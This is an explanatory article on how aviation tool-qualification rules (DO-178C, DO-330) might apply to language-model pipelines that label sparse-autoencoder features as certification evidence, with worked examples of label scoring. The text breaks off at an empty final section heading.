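# Qualifying automated interpretability tools that produce certification evidence

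## Tool qualification and automated feature labelling in brief

Tool qualification is the process of showing that a software tool can be trusted to replace, reduce or automate a required activity without anyone checking its output. In civil aviation, the rules for it are in DO-330. Automated feature labelling comes from research into the inner workings of neural networks. A language model looks at examples of what one small part of a network responds to and writes a short description of that part. Qualification becomes relevant when someone submits these descriptions to an aviation authority as evidence of what a network has learned. No manufacturer is known to have qualified a labeller for this purpose, so any account of how the rules would apply to one is an inference from rules that were written for other tools.

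### What an authority asks of software

Companies that want approval for airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. Although the standard is not law, the circular requires a company that chooses it to follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives harmonised guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

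DO-178C sets objectives and, for each one, gives the activities that satisfy it and describes the evidence that shows it has been met. According to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, there are 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification. How many apply depends on the software level, which is graded from A to E by how severe the consequences of a failure would be. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that level A is for catastrophic failures, which could involve several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, and level E is for failures that have no effect on safety. Level E software has no objectives to meet.

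Some objectives also require independence, which the software vendor Ansys explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item under review. This is meant to prevent the same misunderstanding from affecting both the item and its verification. An applicant receives certification credit for a piece of evidence when an authority accepts that it satisfies an objective.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a notional example from autonomous flight. Reporting a wrong pitch angle could be catastrophic, so the function that reports it gets level A and may fail at most once in a billion approaches. Failing to detect the runway counts as major, so that function gets level C and may fail at most once in ten thousand approaches. In their design, a neural network detects the runway but does not operate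 the controls, and conventional software monitors its output.

### The gap between requirements and weights

Much of the confidence in conventional software comes from traceability. Each requirement is linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases for that code and the results of those tests. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), a developer must also be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement. A reviewer can therefore see that the program meets every requirement and contains nothing extra.

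A neural network's code only multiplies and adds, and it could be the same whether the network looks for runways or for cats. The network's parameters, or weights, determine what it does. These are often millions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit the example data, and nobody wrote them to meet a requirement. Durand and colleagues add that the network uses different subsets of the parameters for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of a single parameter on the result. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the committees drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, similarly states that a machine develops the low-level design and that this design does not trace directly to functional needs.

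Structural coverage, a common measure of testing, also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, but every input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

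Engineers disagree about whether making up for this requires looking inside the network. Durand and colleagues argue that insight into the inner layers may help with debugging but is not necessary for a certification argument. They would instead control the training data, test the network on examples its developers have never seen, and estimate how often it fails across the conditions it will meet. If they are right, an applicant needs no feature labels and does not have to qualify a labeller.

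Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They argue that a network that has learned what a runway looks like can score about the same on a finite test set as one that relies on a coincidence in the images, and that only evidence from inside the networks would tell them apart. EASA's guidance partly supports this view. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it calls for enough technical explainability for developers and certifiers to trace and justify a model's behaviour, with additional safety measures where full insight is not possible.

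### Why a tool needs qualification

Suppose a company's coding standard forbids functions that call themselves. DO-178C has an objective that source code conforms to such standards, and an engineer could meet it by reading the whole program. A code checker can list the violations in minutes. If the engineer reads the program anyway, a fault in the checker does little harm. Usually, though, the company bought the checker to replace that reading. An empty list then counts as evidence that the program has no violations, and if a bug makes the checker skip some files, any violations in them remain in the aircraft's software.

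According to *DO-330 Introduction*, a page by the consultancy AFuzion, the general rule is that a tool needs qualification whenever it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, unless someone verifies its output. Pothon (2013) writes in *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of tools that are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace, since a program may be more reliable than a person at certain kinds of analysis.

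Qualification starts when the tool's user writes the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in the project. For the code checker, these requirements might list the coding rules it has to enforce, the programming language, and the computers it will run on. The user checks whether the requirements are complete and relevant for the credit claimed, then runs the tool in its working environment to check whether it does what the project needs.

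The tool qualification level (TQL) determines how much more the authority expects, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least. The level depends on the software level and on three criteria about how the tool is used. An ordinary code checker falls under TQL-5. Once qualified, it supports only the objective on coding standards, and an applicant has to claim the qualification again for each system.

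### Features, labels and the models that write them

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A photograph taken on approach might become a few hundred numbers for each small patch of the picture. Researchers look for directions, which are combinations of these numbers that appear together when something specific, such as blue sky or runway paint, is in view. They do this because a single number in a large network does not generally stand for one such thing. A feature is a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that is active on some inputs and that researchers treat as one element of what the network represents.

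The most common instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations of the network being studied. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that takes the list of activations x and computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The list f is much longer than x. A decoder then tries to rebuild x as Vf + c, where V and c are also learned. Training rewards a close reconstruction and discourages using many entries at once, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in f are nonzero for any one input. Each entry is a feature, which has no name after training, and the whole set is often called a dictionary.

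In an invented example, feature 2,117 of a runway-detection network is active on patches that show the white stripes painted at the start of a runway. A program collects the twenty patches on which the feature is most active and passes them to a model called the explainer, which writes a short label in ordinary language, "white threshold stripes at the near end of a runway". A second model, the scorer, then grades this label, usually by predicting from it alone where the feature will be active on other patches. The labelling pipeline is the whole system, from feature extraction and the choice of examples to the explainer and the scorer.

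A label is faithful if it correctly describes when the feature is active. The label above could easily fail that test. Suppose feature 2,117 is also active on rows of greenhouses, whose roofs look like parallel white bars from the air, but none of the twenty patches showed a greenhouse. The label would be wrong about the feature even though the explainer described its examples accurately. If the scorer's patches contain no greenhouses either, the label will still get a good grade. Some labels also describe what a feature causes, such as a shift in the network's estimate of where the runway begins. These labels must be right about the effect as well, which example patches alone cannot establish.

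Researchers began using language models to label features because there are too many to label by hand. Kim and colleagues report that SAEs trained on language models typically have dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of example texts, and that studies relying on manual inspection often stop at around a hundred features. At an assumed five minutes per feature, one person would need about 1,400 hours to label the smaller dictionary and nearly 22,000 hours, or about twelve working years, to label the larger. A retrained network would need a new dictionary, whose features would also have to be labelled.

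Small networks create less pressure to automate labelling. The dictionary that Valentin and colleagues built for their landing system has only 512 entries, which would take about a week to label at the same pace. A company could have people write or check every label and avoid the question of tool qualification.

### The labeller as a tool

Suppose instead that the dictionary is too large for that, and that a company wants to show that its detector relies on the runway and not on the haze or colouring of the training images. It runs a labelling pipeline and reports that the features with the most influence on the output have labels about stripes, edges and the horizon, but nobody has compared the labels with the images one by one. Like the code checker, the pipeline has then automated a verification step, and its output goes unchecked. On this reading it is a tool in the sense of the standards,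 and the company would have to qualify it before claiming any credit for the labels. EASA already applies the same reasoning to another part of the machine-learning toolchain. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its guidance calls for qualification of the training environment if an applicant claims credit for it.

A labelling pipeline is harder to inspect than a code checker. A checker applies written rules, and its developer can show which part of the program enforces each one. The main part of a labelling pipeline is itself a neural network, often far larger than the one it describes, and nobody can fully inspect it. DO-330 was modelled on DO-178, as Pothon notes, so at the stricter qualification levels its requirements for a tool's internals resemble DO-178C's requirements for airborne software. At those levels, the company would face the same gap between requirements and weights in the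 tool it brought in to help close that gap. The scorer only partly helps, because it is normally a language model too, and Kim and colleagues warn that its errors may go undetected.

All of this is prospective. DO-178C and DO-330 both date from December 2011, long before anyone used a language model to label a feature. The draft standard for machine learning, ED-324, covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. The committees were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it among the standards under development. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to public comments on them. Valentin and colleagues do propose features as evidence for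 a certifier, but they sorted theirs with a statistical test and checked a selection by eye, without using a language model.

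## How DO-330 and comparable standards classify tools

In aviation, Section 12.2 of DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification and at which level, and DO-330 lists the objectives that the applicant must then meet. EASA accepts this combination as a method of tool qualification. DO-330 is a separate document because its committee wanted other industries to be able to use it, which would let a vendor follow one process for several markets. Pothon explains that each industry defines its own criteria for choosing among the five levels. The objectives for a given level are then the same in every industry.

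### When section 12.2 requires qualification

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires a company to qualify a tool only when nobody verifies the tool's output in the way section 6 describes. Pothon (2015) notes in *Dissimilar tools* that this verification may combine reviews, analyses and other tools, but that together they must satisfy every objective that applies to the output. A company that only spot-checks the output would therefore still have to qualify the tool.

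Code generators, which turn design models into source code, are an example of how qualification can reduce testing. A company can use an unqualified generator if engineers verify the generated code as they would verify code written by hand. But the company then gets credit for only some of the objectives on source code, and it still has to do all the usual testing. With a qualified generator, the company can also get credit towards the tests. It does some of the testing once, on a representative set of input files, while qualifying the tool, and need not repeat it for every new version of the software.

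A second tool, rather than an engineer, could check the generator's output. The checking tool would then need qualification, since nobody checks its output. According to Pothon, this approach has worked for generators that produce configuration files or databases, because someone can specify the exact contents of those files or databases in advance. Source code generated from a model is more complex, and companies usually need several checking tools and some manual review to cover all the objectives.

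### Three criteria and five levels

When a tool needs qualification, the level depends partly on the harm its faults could do. Many faults are harmless. If a code generator crashes, there is no code to install, and if it writes code with syntax errors, the compiler rejects it. Pothon concludes that a fault in a code generator affects safety only when the generated code does not match the model and no later step catches the error.

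DO-178C classifies tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, where a fault in the tool could introduce an error. Code generators are the main example. Criterion 2 applies to a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, if the company also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing another verification process, or a development process that could affect the software. Criterion 3 applies to a tool that could miss an error but replaces only the check it performs.

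The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level, as Rapita Systems sets out:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and other processes are dropped or reduced | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

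*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) points out that tool qualification does not apply to level E software. The report, written at NASA for the FAA, reconstructs the arguments behind DO-178C and DO-330.

For code generators, the required tool level rises with the level of the software. Tools that can only miss errors, such as code checkers, generally need TQL-5, whether a failure of the software they check could bring down the aircraft or cause only a minor problem. The exception is a criterion 2 tool used on level A or B software, which needs TQL-4.

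This exception was new in DO-178C. The previous version, DO-178B, had only two classes, development tools and verification tools. The committee assigned development tools to criterion 1 and split verification tools between criteria 2 and 3. For older verification tools still in use, EASA lets an applicant keep using the old process if the tool needs only TQL-5, but expects requalification if it now needs TQL-4.

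### Why dropping another check raises the level

FAQ D.5, in an appendix to DO-330, illustrates the difference between criteria 2 and 3 with proof tools, which try to establish mathematically that a program has some property, and static code analysers, which examine code without running it. Either kind of tool can fall under either criterion. Pothon explains that the criterion depends only on the credit the applicant claims, and that criterion 2 applies when the applicant uses the tool's results to justify leaving out certain tests.

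An analyser might check source code for arithmetic overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the memory reserved for it. Overflow comes under a DO-178C objective that source code be accurate and consistent. If the applicant claims credit only towards that objective, the analyser falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the applicant also argues that it can skip some tests with extreme inputs because the analyser has ruled out overflow, criterion 2 applies, and the analyser needs TQL-4 on level A or B software. For feature labels, the choice between the two criteria would also depend on what the applicant stops doing because of the tool's output.

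The level is higher because DO-178C relies on successive filters to catch errors. An error that gets past a code review may still show up in a test. In the case of the analyser, the company removes one of these filters because it believes the tool is thorough enough to make that filter unnecessary. If the belief is wrong, there is one less chance to find the error. Pothon gives this explanation in his 2013 booklet, where he writes "criteria 3". He must mean criterion 2, since his 2015 paper and the table by Rapita Systems both raise the level only for criterion 2.

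Rapita Systems gives another example, in which a company uses a qualified code generator and tests the design model instead of the generated code. The model-testing tool falls under criterion 2 because it also replaces testing of the generated code.

An applicant who cannot gather the evidence for TQL-4 can still use the tool. Pothon suggests qualifying it at TQL-5 and claiming credit only for the data the tool checks. The applicant would then have to run the tests it had hoped to drop.

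An applicant could also run two separately built tools on the same data. Pothon thinks that on level A or B software, two TQL-5 tools could replace one TQL-4 tool under criterion 2. The applicant would have to show that neither tool can interfere with the other and that the same error is unlikely to affect both. Shared software libraries would weaken that case, and a shared programming language might too, because both tools would then depend on the same compiler. Two unqualified tools would earn no credit, although Pothon mentions that applicants have sometimes gained acceptance for such a pair in simple tasks like comparing two files.

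These are Pothon's own proposals. An industry forum discussed them without reaching a consensus. He advises applicants to present their case to the authority as early as possible, and he expects the benefit to be small, partly because few commercial tools fall under criterion 2.

### What the levels demand

Most of the objectives for TQL-5 are in Table T-0 of DO-330, which concerns the tool as its user will run it and has no counterpart in DO-178C. Pothon lists seven objectives there, and Holloway and Graydon show that one of them starts only at TQL-4:

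| Objective | What the applicant has to establish | Applies at |
|---|---|---|
| T0-1 | Why the tool needs qualification, and at which level | All levels |
| T0-2 | What the tool must do, in the tool operational requirements | All levels |
| T0-3 | That the tool is correctly installed where engineers will use it | All levels |
| T0-4 | That the operational requirements are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent | TQL-1 to TQL-4 |
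| T0-5 | That the installed tool complies with the operational requirements | All levels |
| T0-6 | That the operational requirements suit the credit claimed | All levels |
| T0-7 | That the tool meets the needs of the project when run there | All levels |

TQL-5 also requires the applicant to identify each version of the tool, keep an archive, and make sure that engineers use only authorised releases. An independent review establishes whether everyone followed the approved plans. The applicant must also check whether any known problem with the tool undermines the operational requirements. This check can be difficult if the vendor discloses little, but the committee kept it because a known fault might reduce the credit the tool deserves.

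Qualifying a tool at TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the developer built it. The company using the tool must state precisely what the tool should output and show that it produces that output.

TQL-4 opens the box part of the way. The developer has to write a second, more detailed set of requirements, called the tool requirements, and show that the tool satisfies them. The operational requirements need only cover the functions that the user relies on. The tool requirements have to cover every function, and the developer must analyse any extra ones to show that they do not disturb the results the user needs. Holloway and Graydon list further evidence for this level:

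- The tool requirements can be traced to the operational requirements, and the algorithms are accurate.
- The requirements define error conditions and instructions for the user.
- The tests cover all the tool requirements.
- The developer has procedures for reporting problems and controlling changes.

TQL-4 has stricter test coverage requirements than DO-178C sets for level D airborne software. DO-178C requires the equivalent analysis only at level C and above.

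TQL-3 adds checks on the developer's source code, which must conform to a written coding standard and be accurate and consistent. The developer must also define standards for the requirements and describe the tool's whole life cycle. The objectives at this level are much like those for level C airborne software.

TQL-2 and TQL-1 extend the scrutiny to external components, meaning software that the tool uses but its developer did not write, such as routines for handling files, allocating memory or displaying messages. At both levels, a reviewer must verify that the developer identified these components and their interfaces correctly. Only TQL-1 also requires tests to exercise each external function the tool uses. According to Rapita Systems, testing at the strictest levels approaches the rigour required for level A software.

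The rules also apply to tools that help qualify other tools, such as a test program used to check a code generator. A helper tool that could introduce an error into the tool being qualified needs the same level as that tool, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5. Criterion 2 does not apply to helper tools, so the second kind stays at TQL-5 even if the developer uses its results to justify dropping other checks.

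### Why the requirements are both verified and validated

Verification checks the tool against its written requirements, while validation determines whether those requirements and the running tool suit the job. DO-178C leaves validation of software requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system. A tool on an engineer's workstation is not part of that system, so DO-330 includes its own validation objectives.

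A code checker can pass verification and still be unfit for its purpose. Suppose its operational requirements list ten coding rules and the checker enforces all ten, which satisfies T0-5. If the project's coding standard has twelve rules, an empty list of violations does not show that the code conforms. T0-6 should expose the gap, because it requires the operational requirements to be reviewed against the credit claimed.

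T0-7, the trial run in the tool's working environment, covers needs missing from the written requirements. The same checker might have a complete list of rules and work well on small samples, but skip files above a certain size, a case the requirements don't mention. Only a run on realistic project files would be likely to reveal the fault.

At TQL-5, where nobody examines the inside of the tool, qualification depends mostly on these objectives. In discussing code generators, Pothon calls the content of the operational requirements the key to claiming that a qualified tool satisfies the verification objectives. The requirements must be detailed enough to show that the tool will detect every kind of error the applicant claims it detects. He expects them to be harder to write for a tool that checks generated source code than for the generator itself, because the checker's requirements must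 cover every way the code might be wrong.

### The user's work and the developer's work

DO-330 distinguishes between the tool user, the team that applies the tool to the airborne software, and the tool developer, who builds and delivers the tool. Both may belong to the same company, but the developer is often a vendor that knows nothing about the aircraft project.

The user decides whether the tool needs qualification, explains the credit claimed, and normally writes the operational requirements. The developer turns these into detailed requirements, a design and code, then tests the result. After delivery, the user installs the tool and validates it in the environment where the project will run it. The user also deals with the certification authority. Both are responsible for version control and quality assurance. For off-the-shelf tools, DO-330 lets the developer write part of the operational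 requirements, which the user then completes for the project.

This division saves work when something changes. A user who replaces a workstation but keeps the same version of the tool may be able to assess the effect without involving the developer. A change to the tool itself requires an analysis of what to reverify.

The step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 is large in practice. A user can meet all the TQL-5 objectives alone, but TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's development. If the vendor does not provide that evidence, the applicant has to produce it.

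### Tool confidence levels in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, classifies tools differently. Clause 11 of its Part 8 starts with tool impact. A tool gets TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor let one go undetected. Every other tool gets TI2.

The company then estimates tool error detection, which is the confidence that some measure will prevent the malfunction or detect the wrong output. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 medium confidence, while TD3 covers all remaining cases. Together, impact and detection give a tool confidence level (TCL):

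| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no impact possible | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: impact possible | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbering is the reverse of aviation's. TCL1 requires no qualification, and TCL3 is the most demanding. At TCL2 and TCL3, the company can use four methods: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard.

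The choice of qualification method depends on the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D (most severe). At TCL3, ISO 26262 highly recommends relying on earlier use of the tool and evaluating its development process for levels A and B. For levels C and D, it highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. The severity of a failure therefore affects the choice of method but not the TCL, whereas in aviation it helps set the tool's level directly.

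ISO 26262 and DO-178C also treat later checks differently. If testing would probably, but not certainly, reveal a code generator's mistakes, a company following ISO 26262 could argue for TD2, which gives TCL2 instead of TCL3. DO-178C has no such middle step in its table. The generator needs no qualification if verification of its output satisfies all the applicable objectives. Otherwise, it falls under criterion 1 at the full level for the software. Another appendix to DO-330, FAQ D.2, discusses lowering a level where other activities would probably have found the same errors, but the applicant has to agree any reduction with the authority. Pothon doubted whether this advice would be easier to apply than the note it replaced in DO-178B.

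IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has a simpler scheme for tools used during development. T1 tools, such as plain text editors, produce no output that can contribute to the executable program. T2 tools support testing or verification and could miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can contribute to the program. T2 roughly matches aviation's criterion 3, and T3 roughly matches criterion 1. No class corresponds to criterion 2, which applies when a company uses one check to justify dropping another.

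*Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, a set of slides comparing all three standards, says the argument behind such requirements is usually implicit. The tables suggest that aviation focuses mainly on what the tool replaces, and the car industry on what would catch its mistakes. Standards in some other industries give less guidance. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, considers how those industries might adopt the processes in ISO 26262 and DO-330.

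### Tools that contain machine learning

The criteria in DO-178C depend on how a company uses a tool's output, not on how the tool works, so they apply to neural network tools as well as conventional code checkers. The objectives in DO-330 are harder to apply to neural network tools because they were written for conventional programs and with the expectation that tools would be deterministic. Several newer documents briefly discuss the subject, but most are unfinished or mainly about something else.

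The closest match is the draft ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, which has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It is not specific to aviation, and its classes may change before the standard is published. An aviation authority would have to accept the scheme before an applicant could use it in place of DO-330.

SAE issued *AIR6276 Use of Models and Tools for Aircraft Systems Development* as an information report in March 2026. It uses "model" to mean an abstract representation of some aspects of a system, such as a simulation of how an aircraft rolls, and its scope does not mention neural networks. The report covers the development of whole aircraft systems and leaves software to DO-178C. Its approach to tools is closer to that of the car industry. Engineers first identify how a tool contributes to a decision, then consider what its errors could do and look for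 ways to reduce the risk. One of the report's two worked examples is a tool that analyses the connections in an avionics network and identifies design problems.

The committees drafting ED-324/ARP6983 now plan to publish it at the end of 2026. It is for aviation products that contain machine learning, such as a network that detects runways from the aircraft. A language model that engineers use on the ground to examine that network is instead a tool.

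Besides its proposed rules, EASA has released a third issue of its AI concept paper for comment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a provision in EASA's guidance on qualifying the training environment, the software that produces a network. By the logic of DO-178C, this software would resemble a criterion 1 tool, because it determines the weights that go into the aircraft and a fault in it could insert an error. A tool that only describes a finished network adds nothing to the aircraft, so it could mislead a certifier but could not change what the network does.

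## How a language model labels a network's features

Most labelling pipelines follow a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in an older language model, GPT-2, and then to grade the descriptions. Single neurons proved hard to describe because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Later pipelines therefore usually label SAE features instead.

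The basic procedure has five steps: record the network's activations, decompose them into features, choose examples for each feature, have an explainer write a label, and have a scorer grade it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source pipeline of this kind in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They applied it to language models, so their examples are short pieces of text.

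### Recording activations

The first step is to run the network on a large body of data, called a corpus, and store the activations. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produce a list of activations for each token. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens, in sequences of 256.

If the corpus contains nothing that a feature responds to, the feature has no examples and cannot get a label. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active on their corpus. When they switched to text closer to the training data, most of those features became active, and the inactive share fell to 1%.

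A partial gap, like the missing greenhouses in the runway example, is harder to notice because the feature still gets a label and nothing in the recorded data contradicts it.

### Decomposing activations into features

The SAE then turns each list of activations into features. It learns to do this from a large set of recorded activations, while the network under study stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains. As before, the encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), and the decoder rebuilds x as x̂ = Vf + c. Each column of V is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the standard form:

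L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by λ, a number the developer chooses. A larger λ produces fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

A small example shows why this favours recurring combinations. Let x = (3, 4), and let every feature direction have length one. Two features pointing along the axes rebuild x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) does so with strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If activations often point that way, training tends to give that direction its own feature. Some SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly, a method called TopK.

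The loss does not require a feature to match a concept that people would recognise. Kim and colleagues describe features with "noisy activation", whose examples have no coherent pattern, and "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept along an arbitrary boundary. For example, one feature might cover some mathematical terms and a second feature the rest. Each feature looks sensible on its own, so a reviewer who checks features one at a time will miss the problem.

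The reconstruction is also imperfect. The error, x − x̂, belongs to no feature, so no label describes it, even if the network relies on it. Retraining an SAE on the same data can also change its features if training starts from different random numbers, as shown in earlier work cited by *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

### Choosing the examples

A feature may be active on thousands of texts, but the explainer receives only a small sample of them. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens each. They expect such short examples to work poorly for features that depend on a longer stretch of text, because the relevant part may lie outside the example.

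The simplest way to choose examples is to take the texts on which the feature is most active. For one feature, this produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. But the feature was also active, less strongly, on "buff" and "Buffy". When Paulo and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activation, the new label covered these words too. A scorer distinguished activating texts from other texts with 74% accuracy using the narrower label and 93% using the wider one.

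For another feature, the strongest examples produced the better label. It described food, often leftovers, and was 89% accurate. Examples from the whole range produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. Either method can produce a poor label, but on average Paulo and colleagues got better scores from sampling the whole range.

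### Writing the label

The explainer receives the examples and written instructions. In the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues, marks surround the tokens on which the feature is active, and numbers after each example give the strength of each activation. The explainer's instructions are to describe briefly what the examples have in common, ignore uninformative examples, and not list several possible interpretations.

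These instructions make labels easy to read but might hide problems. The model writes one short description even for a feature with two unrelated meanings or no pattern. Paulo and colleagues expect such labels to score badly, so detecting them depends on the scorer.

The research group EleutherAI describes two ways a label can fail, using the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every text that activates the feature (high recall) but also many others, such as texts about bus stops (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses the cases with "won't".

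Other labels name the wrong pattern. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer on feedback about its labels, describes a feature whose existing label was about third-person singular verbs, but which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label was plausible because "Hates" is such a verb, but texts written to match the label did not activate the feature.

Kim and colleagues divide explainer failures into "missed syntax", where the label omits a surface pattern such as a shared word ending, and "missed context", where it omits a shared topic or tone.

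Paulo and colleagues found that larger models wrote better labels, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than Llama 3.1 70B, the smaller model they had chosen. Both models scored about as well as a human. The researchers estimated that labelling a million features with Llama would cost $200.

### Grading the label

The scorer reads the label and new examples without seeing where the feature is active. The pipeline then compares the scorer's answers with the recorded activations. There are three common ways to do this.

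In simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens in all the texts. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it in this form, where ā and p̄ are averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

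A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than chance.

The "stop" feature can be scored on three invented texts: "please don't stop now", "they won't stop arguing" and "the next bus stop". Each word counts as one token, which makes twelve tokens. The feature has activation 8 on "stop" in the first two texts and 0 everywhere else. Given the broad label, the scorer predicts 10 on all three occurrences of "stop" and 0 elsewhere. The average activation is 1.33 and the average prediction is 2.5. The top of the fraction is 120, and the two sums under the root are 106.7 and 225, so the score is 120 / 154.9, or 0.77. Predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

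With the narrow label, the scorer predicts 10 only after "don't", and the score falls to 0.67. The broad label scores higher here although it is wrong about bus stops, which fits EleutherAI's observation that simulation favours recall.

In detection, the scorer reads a whole text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The result is often expressed as balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

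Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Suppose there are ten activating texts, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten non-activating texts, four of which mention a bus stop. With the broad label, the scorer accepts all ten activating texts but also the four about buses, so the score is ½ × (1.0 + 0.6) = 0.8. The narrow label gets the same score for the opposite mistake. With it, the scorer rejects all ten non-activating texts but accepts only six of the activating ones, so the score is ½ × (0.6 + 1.0) = 0.8.

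The score depends heavily on which non-activating texts are used. In a random sample, hardly any would contain the word "stop", so the broad label would score close to 1. Paulo and colleagues suggest that using texts that activate similar features could make the test harder.

Fuzzing works on individual tokens. The pipeline marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In "they won't stop arguing", the right answer is yes if "stop" is marked and no if "arguing" is marked. Fuzzing can also be graded by balanced accuracy, but van der Ben and colleagues grade both fuzzing and detection by a related measure, the area under the curve, for which 0.5 is also chance.

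A label can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "is" in phrases like "this is needed because". Its label mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information. The fuzzing score was 0.9, because the scorer easily recognised the verb when the pipeline marked it. The detection score was only 0.43, because so many texts contain such a verb that the label hardly helps to pick out the ones in which the feature is active.

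Fuzzing and detection are also cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that grading 100,000 labels with Llama would cost about $600 to $700 by either method and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

A label's score can be wrong because the scorer misreads a good label, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random draw of examples could also change which features scored best.

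### Tracing an error to its source

A low score does not reveal which step failed, and some errors need not lower the score at all. The likely effects follow from how the tests work:

| Step | Error that can enter | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The corpus lacks some of the situations in which the feature is active | None, if the scorer's examples come from the same corpus |
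| Decomposition | The feature is active on unrelated things | Lower |
| Decomposition | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Often none |
| Choice of examples | The explainer sees only the strongest activations | Lower, if the scorer also sees weaker ones |
| Explainer | The label is too broad | Lower, if the non-activating examples include near misses |
| Explainer | The label is too narrow | Lower, if the scorer's examples include the cases it misses |
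| Scorer | It misjudges a label or an example | Higher or lower |

Kim and colleagues try to separate these causes by collecting three labels for each feature from different explainers and grading each label in three ways. A person looks at the examples before reading the labels. If the person sees a pattern that all the explainers missed, the explainers are at fault. If the examples show no pattern and the labels disagree, the SAE is more likely to be at fault. The method depends on human judgement and reveals little about situations missing from the corpus.

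### What a feature causes

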